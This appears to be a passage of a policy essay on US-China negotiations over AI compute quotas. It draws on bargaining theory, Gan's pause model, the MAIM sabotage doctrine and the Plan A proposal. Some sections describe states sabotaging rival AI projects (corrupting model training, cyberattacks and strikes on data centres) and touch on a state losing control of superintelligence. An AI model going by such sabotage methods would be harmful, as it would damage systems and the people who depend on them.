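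If the states don't settle at once, the average wait is the gap in value between the two deals, divided by the product of the discount rate and (1 + both states' yearly costs of having no deal − the gap). The discount rate measures how much less a state values benefits that come later. In Fearon's example, the gap is 1, each state's yearly cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10%, so the average wait is one year and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63%. With a discount rate of 5%, the average wait would be two years, and with 2% it would be five. These are worst cases, since the model also has equilibria in which one side may concede immediately.

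States that care more about the future take longer to reach an agreement, because better terms are worth more if they will last. This partly contradicts the usual argument that such states cooperate more easily. They are more likely to keep an agreement, because each fears losing its later benefits, but they also have more reason to hold out for a better one. A permanent compute ratio would therefore be especially hard to settle. Fearon's model predicts quicker agreement on terms that expire soon, which favours something like a five-year 5 to 3 ratio, provided that neither government expects the first ratio to become the starting point for the next.

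The evidence for the prediction is only suggestive. Fearon compares long disputes over borders and civil-war settlements with quick agreements on matters such as currency intervention, but those cases differ in much more than how long the terms will last. The model also allows only two deals, and bargaining theory makes no clear prediction about delay when many deals are possible, as with compute ratios.

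American policy in the 1950s resembles the model more closely. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. He argued that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes this as evidence that Dulles saw the arms race as costly but expected Moscow to give way first. An American official today could reason the same way about Huawei's chip output, while a Chinese official who expected domestic chips to improve could see an equally good reason to wait.

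Verification had become easier by the time of SALT I, the talks that produced the US-Soviet arms agreements of 1972, because satellites could count many of the weapons. Fearon finds that the main obstacles by then were agreeing on the number and placement of missile defences and, even more, on which missiles to count and what relative levels to allow. Negotiators limiting compute would face similar questions about whether to count rented chips and chips held abroad, and what unit to measure compute in.

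Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. A state that would suffer badly without a deal is less tempted to cheat. China would therefore be most likely to keep to a small quota while it still expected to do badly in an unrestrained race.

The lack of public negotiation over a compute ratio is poor evidence that no acceptable ratio exists, because governments that expect a limit to be unenforceable have little reason to bargain seriously over its terms. In Fearon's account, they may instead discuss verification, sign something vague or not bargain at all. The undefined "minimum guardrails" of the Shenzhen meeting are consistent with this account, but they are equally consistent with neither side wanting a compute limit on any terms.

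### Invented numbers, divided governments and disputed risks

Gan states that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z, and the low-risk figures above are just as hypothetical. We can't use them to predict whether Washington would accept parity, but varying them shows which conclusions depend on the assumed values. In the high-risk case with race shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the United States accepts parity unless control is worth more than 30 times as much as survival without it. In the low-risk case, it rejects parity even if control is worth only as much as survival without it.

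Z may be smaller than talk of dominance suggests. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people) would not let a state safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons. If so, the loser of the race would keep its most important protection. A smaller Z would widen the range somewhat, but even with Z at 1, the low-risk American minimum would be 0.65, just too high for a 5 to 3 ratio.

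Gan's assumption that racing costs more than pausing is more fragile. It makes sense for a military programme that produces nothing else, but AI compute also earns money, so a quota might make both countries poorer. In the low-risk case with agreed race shares, no deal is possible if each country loses more than 0.06 on balance from the treaty, on a scale where survival is worth 1. In the high-risk case, a deal is possible even if each loses up to 0.9. A government that expected large economic benefits from AI and little danger would have no reason to accept a limit on any terms.

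The formula also treats each state as one person. Fearon does the same in his 1995 article, but he acknowledges that leaders may choose a war when others will bear the losses, and he considers such cases very important in practice. The executives and officials who gain most from an AI race would likewise bear only part of its risks. Jervis attributes the unprecedented progress in arms control under Gorbachev more to changes within the Soviet Union than to ingenuity or shifts in the balance of power.

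In a divided government, the acceptance condition must hold separately for everyone who can block the treaty. Suppose the president expects the United States to win 0.8 of the control, and a group of senators with enough votes to stop ratification expects 0.9. In the low-risk case, the senators need a share of at least 0.85, but China will not let the United States have more than 0.84. The president and China would have reached a deal, but the senators' greater optimism prevents it.

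A government may also doubt that racing adds any danger, and experts disagree about this. Miles Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues that competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. If Kreps is right, a limit that prolonged the uncertainty could raise the risk it was meant to reduce. With no difference in risk and the same small saving in costs, the bargaining range would be less than 0.06 wide. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are correct. The acceptance condition also depends on beliefs, since a government will act on its own estimates of p₀ and p₂.

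The terms also depend on which government fears the race more. If only China thinks the race is very dangerous, China will accept any split, and the United States can hold out for a share of at least 0.75. If only the United States thinks so, both governments would accept an American share between 0.28 and 0.84. Splitting the difference would give the United States about 0.87 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. Each government therefore has an incentive to hide its own fear and increase its rival's.

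Someone who values stability can still see an advantage in frightening the other side, as Schelling did. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, contrasts *Strategy and Arms Control* with a memo that Schelling wrote during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The memo advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk to the Soviets, not to win the battle. The American official Paul Nitze later objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and the Americans six with twelve.

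Beijing could suspect that American warnings about AI are meant to preserve an American lead, and Washington could suspect that Chinese warnings are meant to slow the United States down. Going by Fearon's 1995 model, statements alone would not remove these suspicions, because a government that wasn't worried could make them too. A government would be more convincing if it restricted its own companies and accepted some loss by doing so. Trump's refusal to allow strong regulation of AI suggests that the United States has little fear of AI, whatever he believes privately. Too much fear can also be a problem. Gan finds that a country that fears the race enough could not credibly threaten to resume it if the other side cheated.

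Suspicion can stop both governments from seeing a bargaining range that the real risks would justify. Evidence that neither side controls, such as a serious accident or the results of tests that both could repeat, would be harder to dismiss than a warning. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could therefore matter to a future quota, even though it doesn't limit compute. If the same test result alarmed officials in both governments, they would have a reason to revise their risk estimates together.

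## How much power a compute lead gives

The bargaining calculations above treated a state's share of compute as its share of strategic control. But a government considering a 5 to 3 ratio would want to know what its rival could do with the extra chips. If a state with 100 units of compute could overpower one with 60, the state with 60 would have good reason to refuse, even if the treaty made it safer and richer for a few years. It could sign without much fear if the extra 40 units only earned its rival more money.

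### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Realism is the school of international relations that starts from the absence of any authority above states. The realist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states must ask which of them will gain more from a deal, because the one that gains more may use the surplus to harm the other. Joseph Grieco concluded in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a state will turn down a deal that brings it large benefits if it expects its partner to do better. Such a state may have no wish to dominate others. Grieco calls it a "defensive positionalist", meaning that it mainly wants to stop others from improving their position relative to its own.

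Suppose a deal gives state A a benefit of 6 and state B a benefit of 4. Let r be the weight that each state puts on the difference between the two benefits, and 1 − r the weight it puts on its own. B values the deal at 4(1 − r) + r(4 − 6), or 4 − 6r, so it refuses if r is more than two thirds, even though the deal would leave it 4 better off. A values the deal at 6 − 4r, which is at least 2, so A always accepts. More generally, a state refuses when its own benefit divided by its rival's is less than r. A state with r = 0.9 insists on near equality, while one with r = 0.1 would let its rival gain almost ten times as much.

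In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) accepted the realist premises but objected that Grieco had ignored the status quo. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Grieco's own formula also permits some unequal deals. It multiplies the gap between the two states' benefits by a sensitivity coefficient, then subtracts the result from the state's own benefit. Lieshout calculates that with a coefficient of 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 has a net benefit of 0.5 and accepts.

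Who counts as the loser also depends on the baseline. In 1993 India and China reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after 1962. This was a loss for India compared with the border it wanted, but no change from the existing line. Compute quotas have the same ambiguity. If the United States stays at 100 units and China may grow from 10 to 60, both benefit from a safer race, but only China also gets room to grow. Measured from today's holdings, China gains more, even though the United States has the bigger quota. Chinese officials who start from equal rights would say the United States gains more, because China's quota is 40 units short of parity. Each government could therefore sincerely believe that the other was getting the better deal.

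Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less so when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a third state, C, stays out of the deal and gains nothing, and B compares its gain with the average gain of its two rivals. That average is 3, so B values the deal at 4 − 3r and accepts it whatever r is, because B falls behind A but pulls ahead of C. This effect is weak for the United States and China, because neither has another rival of comparable size.

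It also matters whether a state can use an advantage to do harm. In Powell's model, from *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states don't value relative gains for their own sake, but they worry about them when a rival would lose little enough by fighting to turn its gains into an attack. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), drawing on a later article by Powell, adds that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, because concern about relative gains results from a state's security environment, including whether attack is easier than defence.

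On this view, r is a forecast of harm. In the example, B ends up 2 behind A, so it should refuse only if it would later lose more than 2 units for each unit of A's advantage. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the matter without settling it. Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. But with Powell's approach, a government can at least try to estimate how much damage a rival could do with a given lead in compute.

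### From chips to research speed

A state can use compute to develop better models or to run more copies of the models it already has. These two uses probably have quite different returns.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. A 10 to 1 lead in compute then becomes a lead of about 3.2 to 1 in research speed, and a 5 to 3 lead becomes about 1.3 to 1. Gan chose this exponent (0.5) and did not measure it. The table also shows the results with weaker and stronger returns.

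| Compute ratio | Speed ratio, exponent 0.3 | Speed ratio, exponent 0.5 | Speed ratio, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 7 to 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 5 to 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Uncertainty about the exponent matters a great deal when the compute ratio is 10 to 1 but very little when it is 5 to 3, so two governments that disagreed about the returns to compute could still agree fairly closely on how a 5 to 3 ratio would affect research.

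These ratios also hold only if both states devote the same share of their compute to research. In Gan's example, a leading lab at full speed puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. If the United States split 100 units this way, it would have 50 for capability research. With a quota of 60 units, China could nearly match that by putting 80%, or 48 units, into capability research, but it would have only 12 left for customers and safety. If China's quota were 10 units, the United States would still have more than five times as much compute for capability research, even if China put 95% of its quota there.

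The record up to 2026 suggests that a lead in AI depends on more than compute. If China did research at a third of the American speed and borrowed nothing, it would fall roughly another eight months behind every year. With an exponent of 0.3, it would still fall six months further behind each year. Yet its best models are only three to nine months behind in total. Rented American chips may explain some of the difference, but ideas spreading from leader to follower probably explain more.

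Gan's model includes this borrowing, with the follower closing about 10.6% of the capability gap each month by picking up what the leader has already worked out. Borrowing accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, though Gan derived that share from an assumed six-month lag and an assumed catch-up time. The follower in that example is also weaker than China. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, while a state with a tenth of the leader's compute should reach 32% under the square-root rule. Interpolating between other cases in the paper, where the follower has more research capacity, gives a borrowed share of around 55% for a state with a tenth of the compute.

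Borrowing can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, because the closer it gets, the less there is to copy. A follower with enough compute hardly needs to copy. In the same model, a follower whose own research runs at 71% of the leader's speed can stay six months behind without borrowing anything. A 5 to 3 compute ratio would let it run at 77% of the leader's speed. Washington could therefore accept that ratio and still expect to lead, but it could no longer hope to extend its lead much by keeping American methods secret.

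When it comes to running models, ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model, so the square root doesn't help the weaker side. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, argues that this could make chips the basis of national economic power. A large group of capable AI agents would do the work of a skilled workforce, so a country could in effect buy labour by buying chips.

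At a ratio of 5 to 3, China could run 60 such agents for every 100 American ones if the models were equally efficient. A Chinese model that needed 40% less compute per task would close that gap, at least until American firms copied it. At 10 to 1, the model would have to need 90% less. A state that cared mostly about using AI throughout its economy might therefore mind a small quota more than one that cared about reaching the frontier first.

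### A race with a finish line

American policy is often based on the assumption that the AI race has a winner. According to Lawfare, the idea of a race with China is central to the Trump administration's turn against AI regulation. The worst case for the loser is what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", in which one state gains AI powerful enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents and dictate terms to them. They compare the imbalance to that between the conquistadors and the Aztecs.

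If such a prize exists, even a small gap in compute could decide who gets it. Gan describes a period of very fast progress that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Better models speed up research, so the second half of the progress takes only about the last three months. The table adapts Gan's equations to two states that start the period with equally advanced AI, put the same share of compute into research and share no ideas. Each state's compute doubles every six months, so the ratio of their compute stays fixed.

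| China's compute per 100 American units | American lead in research speed | China finishes | China's progress when the US finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 to 1 | 15 months later | 15% |
| 25 | 2 to 1 | 9 months later | 26% |
| 60 | 1.3 to 1 | 3 months later | 52% |
| 90 | 1.05 to 1 | 18 days later | 84% |

With 60 units, China would finish only three months after the United States, but it would be barely halfway when the United States finished. Borrowed ideas would narrow these gaps, perhaps by a lot. Still, a government that believed in a strategic monopoly would set r close to 1. Beijing would see little safety in any ratio short of parity, and Washington would think parity gave China an even chance of controlling the world.

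*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that if one side can eliminate the other, there is no next round in which to punish cheating. The usual hope that repeated dealings will make rivals cooperate therefore fails here too.

A quota could still help if it kept both states' total compute far too low to reach the finish. The totals would then matter more than the ratio. If compute doubled twice a year at a ratio of 5 to 3, China would be agreeing to lose slowly. With low enough totals, the same ratio would leave China in a worse starting position if the treaty collapsed, which is a serious concession but one a government could survive.

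It's far from certain that the first to finish would win anything so complete. The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, trace much of the American policy debate to a disagreement about whether rivals can copy each breakthrough quickly. Some people expect that they can, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive, so that an early lead lasts. The small gap between American and Chinese models supports the first view for now, but it comes from a period in which people still did most of the research, so it is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does nearly all of it.

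### Competition without a finish line

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, sees several AI races rather than one. His January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, describes separate contests over frontier models, computing infrastructure, global standards and the use of AI in machines such as robots and military vehicles. A lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

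Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different areas. In this account, compute is the biggest American advantage because it lets American firms train larger models and serve more customers. But the best Chinese models are already almost as good as American ones for drafting text, routine programming and many other everyday tasks.

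A lead in compute would then resemble a lead in steel or shipping, making a country richer and somewhat stronger but leaving its rival years to respond and other strengths to draw on. With r at 0.3, the United States would accept a treaty that benefited it only a third as much as it benefited China. It could accept a compute ratio of 5 to 3, and possibly parity. China could tolerate 10 to 1 for a while, as it does now, but a permanent freeze would hurt it if the number of AI workers a country can run comes to determine its output.

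Governments that see AI this way would need another reason to want a quota. Kahl recommends that the United States engage China on the risks they share. If one of those risks persuaded both governments to sign, the low value of r would make an unequal ratio bearable.

Kahl also treats compute as important, warning that selling H200 chips to China could help Chinese firms spread slightly less advanced but cheaper AI around the world and build it into factories and infrastructure. Washington might therefore resist a larger Chinese quota to protect markets, even if it did not fear losing a race to superintelligence. It could presumably accept compensation for lost markets more easily than for lost security.

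### Safety through the threat of sabotage

A weaker state might also protect itself by threatening to wreck any project that could make its rival dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state saw its rival bid for sole control of superintelligence, it could covertly corrupt the training of the rival's models, launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Since each side knows this, neither should make such a bid.

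*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the AI powers' situation, because data centres are large and fragile and states have strong reasons to act. A rival that built superintelligence could threaten other states' survival, and one that lost control of it could threaten everyone's. States have considered such attacks before. The United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack.

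If MAIM works, a state can manage with less compute than its rival, provided it knows what the rival is building and can stop it. China could feel reasonably safe with 60 units, or even 10, and the United States would lose less by accepting parity because it could not have used its lead to win a monopoly. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures, including more transparency into data centres, which a compute treaty would also need. However, they don't propose equal holdings, and they urge states to keep competing and to secure their own supply of chips.

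The ratio would still affect how well the threat of sabotage worked. Suppose the United States had 100 units of compute and sabotage disabled 50. At a ratio of 5 to 3, the United States would fall behind China, which would have 60. At 10 to 1, it would still have five times as much as China. A country with plenty of spare compute could also move a damaged project elsewhere, and it might have better AI to defend its networks. The threat therefore protects a weaker state less as the gap grows, though sabotage could still delay the stronger state if its most advanced work was concentrated in a few places.

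MAIM could also fail because of a mistake. Training a large commercial model may look much like a bid for dominance from outside, so a nervous government might attack the wrong project. The project's owner might then retaliate by attacking data centres, or do something worse. A government that doubted its intelligence services would want a compute ratio that kept it safe without relying on sabotage.

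The table sets out roughly what each view of AI would let the two governments accept. It leaves aside pride and domestic politics.

| View of AI | Beijing could accept | Washington could accept | Deal open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner takes all | Parity, or totals too low for anyone to win | A large lead, or totals too low for anyone to win | Very low totals only |
| Steady competition | 5 to 3, or 10 to 1 for a time | 5 to 3, perhaps parity | 5 to 3, if either wants a quota |
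| Sabotage deters a bid for dominance | Any ratio at which its threat still works | A smaller lead, perhaps parity | 5 to 3 or parity |

The governments may disagree about how much power a compute lead gives. If Washington expected one winner and Beijing expected steady competition, Beijing might accept a quota modestly smaller than Washington's, but Washington would refuse to allow Beijing a quota anywhere near that large.

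### Why nuclear weapons are different

Large inequalities in nuclear forces can be tolerable because a state needs only enough weapons to make attacking it disastrous for the attacker. Suppose one state has 3,000 warheads and another has 300. If the stronger state struck first and destroyed 90% of the smaller force, it would still face 30 warheads that could destroy its largest cities, so the weaker state can deter an attack. Another thousand warheads would help the stronger state only if they let it find and destroy the last 30.

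Waltz held that nuclear weapons decisively change how some states provide for their security, even without a higher authority to keep the peace. By Powell's reasoning, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that a rival's other gains are much less dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union still bargained over missile numbers in the SALT talks, so having enough weapons doesn't make governments indifferent to how their arsenal compares with a rival's.

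Unlike nuclear weapons, compute has no point at which a state has enough. Thirty surviving units of compute can't punish a state that has 3,000, and each extra unit can still speed up research or run more agents. The state with less compute relies for protection mostly on its nuclear arsenal, along with whatever ability it has to sabotage its rival's projects. As long as that arsenal could survive a first strike, a smaller compute quota would threaten the state's income and influence more than its existence.

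Advanced AI could weaken that protection. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sensors and models that reveal where submarines are hiding, systems that locate mobile missile launchers, and missile defences that could stop whatever survives. China would have more cause to worry about these than the United States, because its arsenal is smaller, though growing. Beijing could accept a compute ratio while its launchers were hard to find, but might find the same ratio intolerable once American AI could locate them. If the two sides could verify it, an agreement not to use AI to hunt each other's submarines and launchers might do more to make a smaller quota acceptable to China than another 10 or 20 units of compute.

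## How time changes the bargain

A compute ratio that suits both governments when they sign may suit only one of them five years later. A state that expects to grow stronger has little reason to accept a permanent limit based on its present weakness, while one that expects to grow weaker has to worry that its rival will later use today's concessions against it. Either concern can prevent a deal, even if both governments agree on how dangerous the race is and who would win it today.

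### Promises about future power

Robert Powell analysed this problem in his 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem*. No authority above states can hold them to their promises, so a state that becomes stronger can demand new terms whatever it agreed to when it was weak. Its rival knows this in advance. If power will shift far and fast enough, the declining state may do better by fighting at once than by accepting anything the rising state can credibly offer.

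Suppose states A and B share $100 a year for two years. Either can start a fight in either year, which costs each of them $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win 80% of the time in the first year but only 10% in the second. Fighting in the first year is worth $140 to A (80% of $200, minus $20). If A waits, B can expect $70 from a fight in the second year (90% of $100, minus $20) and won't accept less, so A can get at most $30 that year. Even if B gave A all $100 in the first year, A would get at most $130 in total, so A fights. Both would be better off if B gave A $100 in the first year and $45 in the second, but B would have no reason to pay the $45 once it could expect more from fighting.

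Without a deal on AI, rival powers would race, but they would not necessarily go to war. A government that expects its lead to shrink might therefore race while it is still ahead, even if it would prefer a limit it could trust to last.

It isn't obvious which government that is. The American share of new compute has been rising, but Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world total will grow from about 11% to 15% by 2031, while the United States will have a little under 70%. That would narrow the US-China ratio to about 4.6 to 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has proposed his own US-China deal, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026) that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side.

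If China expects its position to improve with time, a freeze at 10 to 1 would deny it all of that improvement, and its loss would grow every year. The United States would have little to fear from the treaty's collapse, because it would still have the lead it had at signing. Under a common cap of 40 units, China could start growing immediately, while the United States would have to make deep cuts and hope that China did not exploit its new strength later. If the treaty then collapsed, China would keep the data centres and chip factories it had built to fill its quota. So a freeze is most likely to fail late, once China is strong enough to reject it, while the common cap is most likely to fail at the start, because Washington won't sign.

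If the United States is pulling ahead, it would refuse a freeze and China might welcome one. A freeze appeals to whichever government expects to lose ground, so neither will want one if both expect to gain.

An agreement could follow the expected shift instead, for example by raising China's quota in steps from 15 units to 60 over ten years. China would have less to gain by leaving, and the United States would never concede more than one step at a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, also proposes to reach its final terms in stages. The two countries would find it difficult to agree on how fast China's compute would have grown without a treaty. On Europe 2031's assumption, China would have only about 22 units for every 100 American ones in 2031,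 so even a quota of 30 at that date would be better for China than waiting.

### A pause that gets harder to police

Time can also weaken enforcement. Gan models a leader and a follower that agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, Gan's term for borrowing from the leader.

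The follower advances at a speed of *a* + δG, where *a* is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the last stretch depends almost entirely on the follower's own research. If *a* stays constant, the follower needs ln(1 + δG/*a*)/δ months to catch a leader that has stopped. If diffusion provides about 80% of the follower's initial speed, the follower takes 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

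The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries' compute keeps growing. With compute doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it cheated after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the capability gap is the same.

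A shorter window requires more monitoring. Gan measures monitoring as the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a violation in progress. In the main example, successful cheating is worth 3.2 to the follower, compared with 2.5 for complying and 1.0 for a race. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching the follower in time, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as complying. With a 12-month window, 0.032 discoveries a month are enough to give inspectors that chance.

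Each country gains 1.5 by avoiding a race, which justifies enough monitoring to produce at most about 0.056 discoveries a month. The window reaches its critical length of 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

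This is a weak standard of deterrence. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that rate to 10% would take about 0.19 discoveries a month even at the start, more than three times what either country would accept.

A follower with more compute relies less on diffusion and catches up faster. Gan gives results for followers with different research capacities. The table lists these capacities as amounts of compute, converted using the model's square-root rule.

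| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main example) | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never starts |

A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Parity is therefore harder to police than inequality in this model. A ratio of 5 to 3 is not much easier, since catch-up would take about 5.6 months by Gan's formula for a follower that borrows nothing, which is also too short. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last about nine months at 5 to 3 and about five months at parity.

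The 18.9-month figure applies to a follower much weaker than China. With a tenth of the leader's compute, China would fall between the second and third rows of the table, and cooperation would last roughly six months.

Inequality can also shorten cooperation or prevent it. If the leader would win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less by avoiding the race and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation lasts only 2.9 months. At 62.5%, the American share in a 5 to 3 split, cooperation could not start. If the follower expected less than a third of the control, it could not credibly threaten to resume the race, so it could not deter the leader from cheating. Gan varies compute and control separately, but a larger compute lead would presumably affect both, making it harder for China to cheat successfully but giving it more reason to try.

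The dates assume that compute grows throughout the pause, which shortens catch-up time. If a quota held both sides' compute constant, catch-up time would stay at its initial length unless better algorithms shortened it. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the main example, though, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still finish first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

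The follower in the model also uses its whole research programme to cheat. But under an inspected quota, a secret project would have to rely mostly on undeclared compute. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before a deal. Equal quotas would therefore matter most if China expelled the inspectors and raced openly.

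In the model, inspectors also never raise a false alarm, a government that starts cheating can't stop, and the cost of monitoring doesn't include any harm from secrets that inspectors might learn. That cost and the payoffs are illustrative, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

### Plan A and the shift towards 5 to 3

The most detailed proposal for a US-China deal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, July 2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. They inspect each other's declared chips and publish their AI research. Compute keeps growing, by a factor of about 100 between 2030 and 2033 and another factor of 100 by 2040.

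*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the United States' share of the world's compute before the deal at 80%, China's at 8% and the rest of the world's at 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. The ratio of American to Chinese compute thus falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1, very close to 5:3.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would not give up its compute lead, and that the deal would lock in some of it. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because China could read the published research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, calls the result an "enforced tie" that would favour China, since it is losing the race. The tie would apply only to algorithms, and the United States would keep a modest lead in chips.

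Plan A deals with the commitment problem by making the shift in compute reversible. Each country builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. New chips also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. If the deal fails, the two sides destroy the new compute and return to roughly the amount they had before the deal. The United States could then let China's compute grow without relying on a promise that China would never use the new chips in a race.

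Kokotajlo suggests that China might accept unequal limits if its leaders came to fear losing control of AI. Even if they don't, they might realise that the American compute advantage will keep them from catching up before superintelligence arrives. He concedes that they probably hold neither view now, and that they probably won't want a deal as long as they expect to prevail in the long run.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Beijing may never accept this reasoning. China already leads in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other industries, so its leaders could be only a few months behind in AI and still feel that their country was rising. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally does. That reasonably explains who would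 ask for a deal, but not whether both sides would want one at the same time, since China might become willing just when Washington feels safest without one.

Forethought objects that the deal would leave China much stronger if it broke down. China would have far more compute than before, and it would know the American algorithms. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old compute ratio, but China would still know the algorithms and probably the better ways of making chips that it had learned by then. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports an estimate from Plan A's own analysis that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

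The threat of destruction may also be hard to carry out. If the United States cheated, China would have a strong reason not to retaliate, because both countries would lose their new data centres and China would fall from about half of American compute to a tenth. Carrying out the threat would be more attractive to the United States, since ending the deal would restore its tenfold lead, but it would also lose an enormous amount of compute. A clause meant to reassure the United States about China's rise would therefore leave China worried about keeping its gains.

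Kokotajlo accepts that a country might choose not to retaliate, but expects it to retaliate if it is frightened enough. If it isn't, that would suggest safety research had made the rival's project less alarming, and the world would still have had several extra years to prepare. This answers the worry about an AI catastrophe better than the one about relative power, because a government can be confident that its rival's AI is safe and still fear what the rival will do with it. Another Plan A author acknowledges in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that slowing down can use up a country's lead and leave more compute for a faster race later.

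Forethought would rather countries stopped building chips and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls that a "very reasonable alternative" but prefers Plan A, partly because countries can destroy new chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Stopping chip production would also keep China's compute at about a tenth of the American total. That might suit the United States, but it would remove one of China's main reasons to sign.

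Friedman thinks every version of the deal has trouble satisfying both powers. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken the rules, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting them as relative power changes.

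Kokotajlo replies that negotiators can add and remove concessions until both sides are satisfied, and that the authors have no strong view on the exact terms. Adjusting concessions works only if some set of terms is acceptable to both sides. If both feared the race enough, many sets of terms would be acceptable, so Friedman is too quick to assume that each side would refuse what the other demands. If both governments care mainly about who leads, Friedman is probably right, and further bargaining over the details would not help.

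### Pressure first, limits later

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, advises nearly the opposite of Plan A, which offers China a way to grow inside an agreement. He would first put maximum pressure on China and widen the gap, worsening its position outside an agreement so that Beijing would come to want limits.

Kokotajlo's account of why China might sign partly supports this. A government that realised it could not catch up would gain more from a deal, and a wider gap might make it realise this sooner. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that export controls have already been very successful, and that Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes and illicit copying of American models. On that view, stricter enforcement could make China's weakness much harder to ignore.

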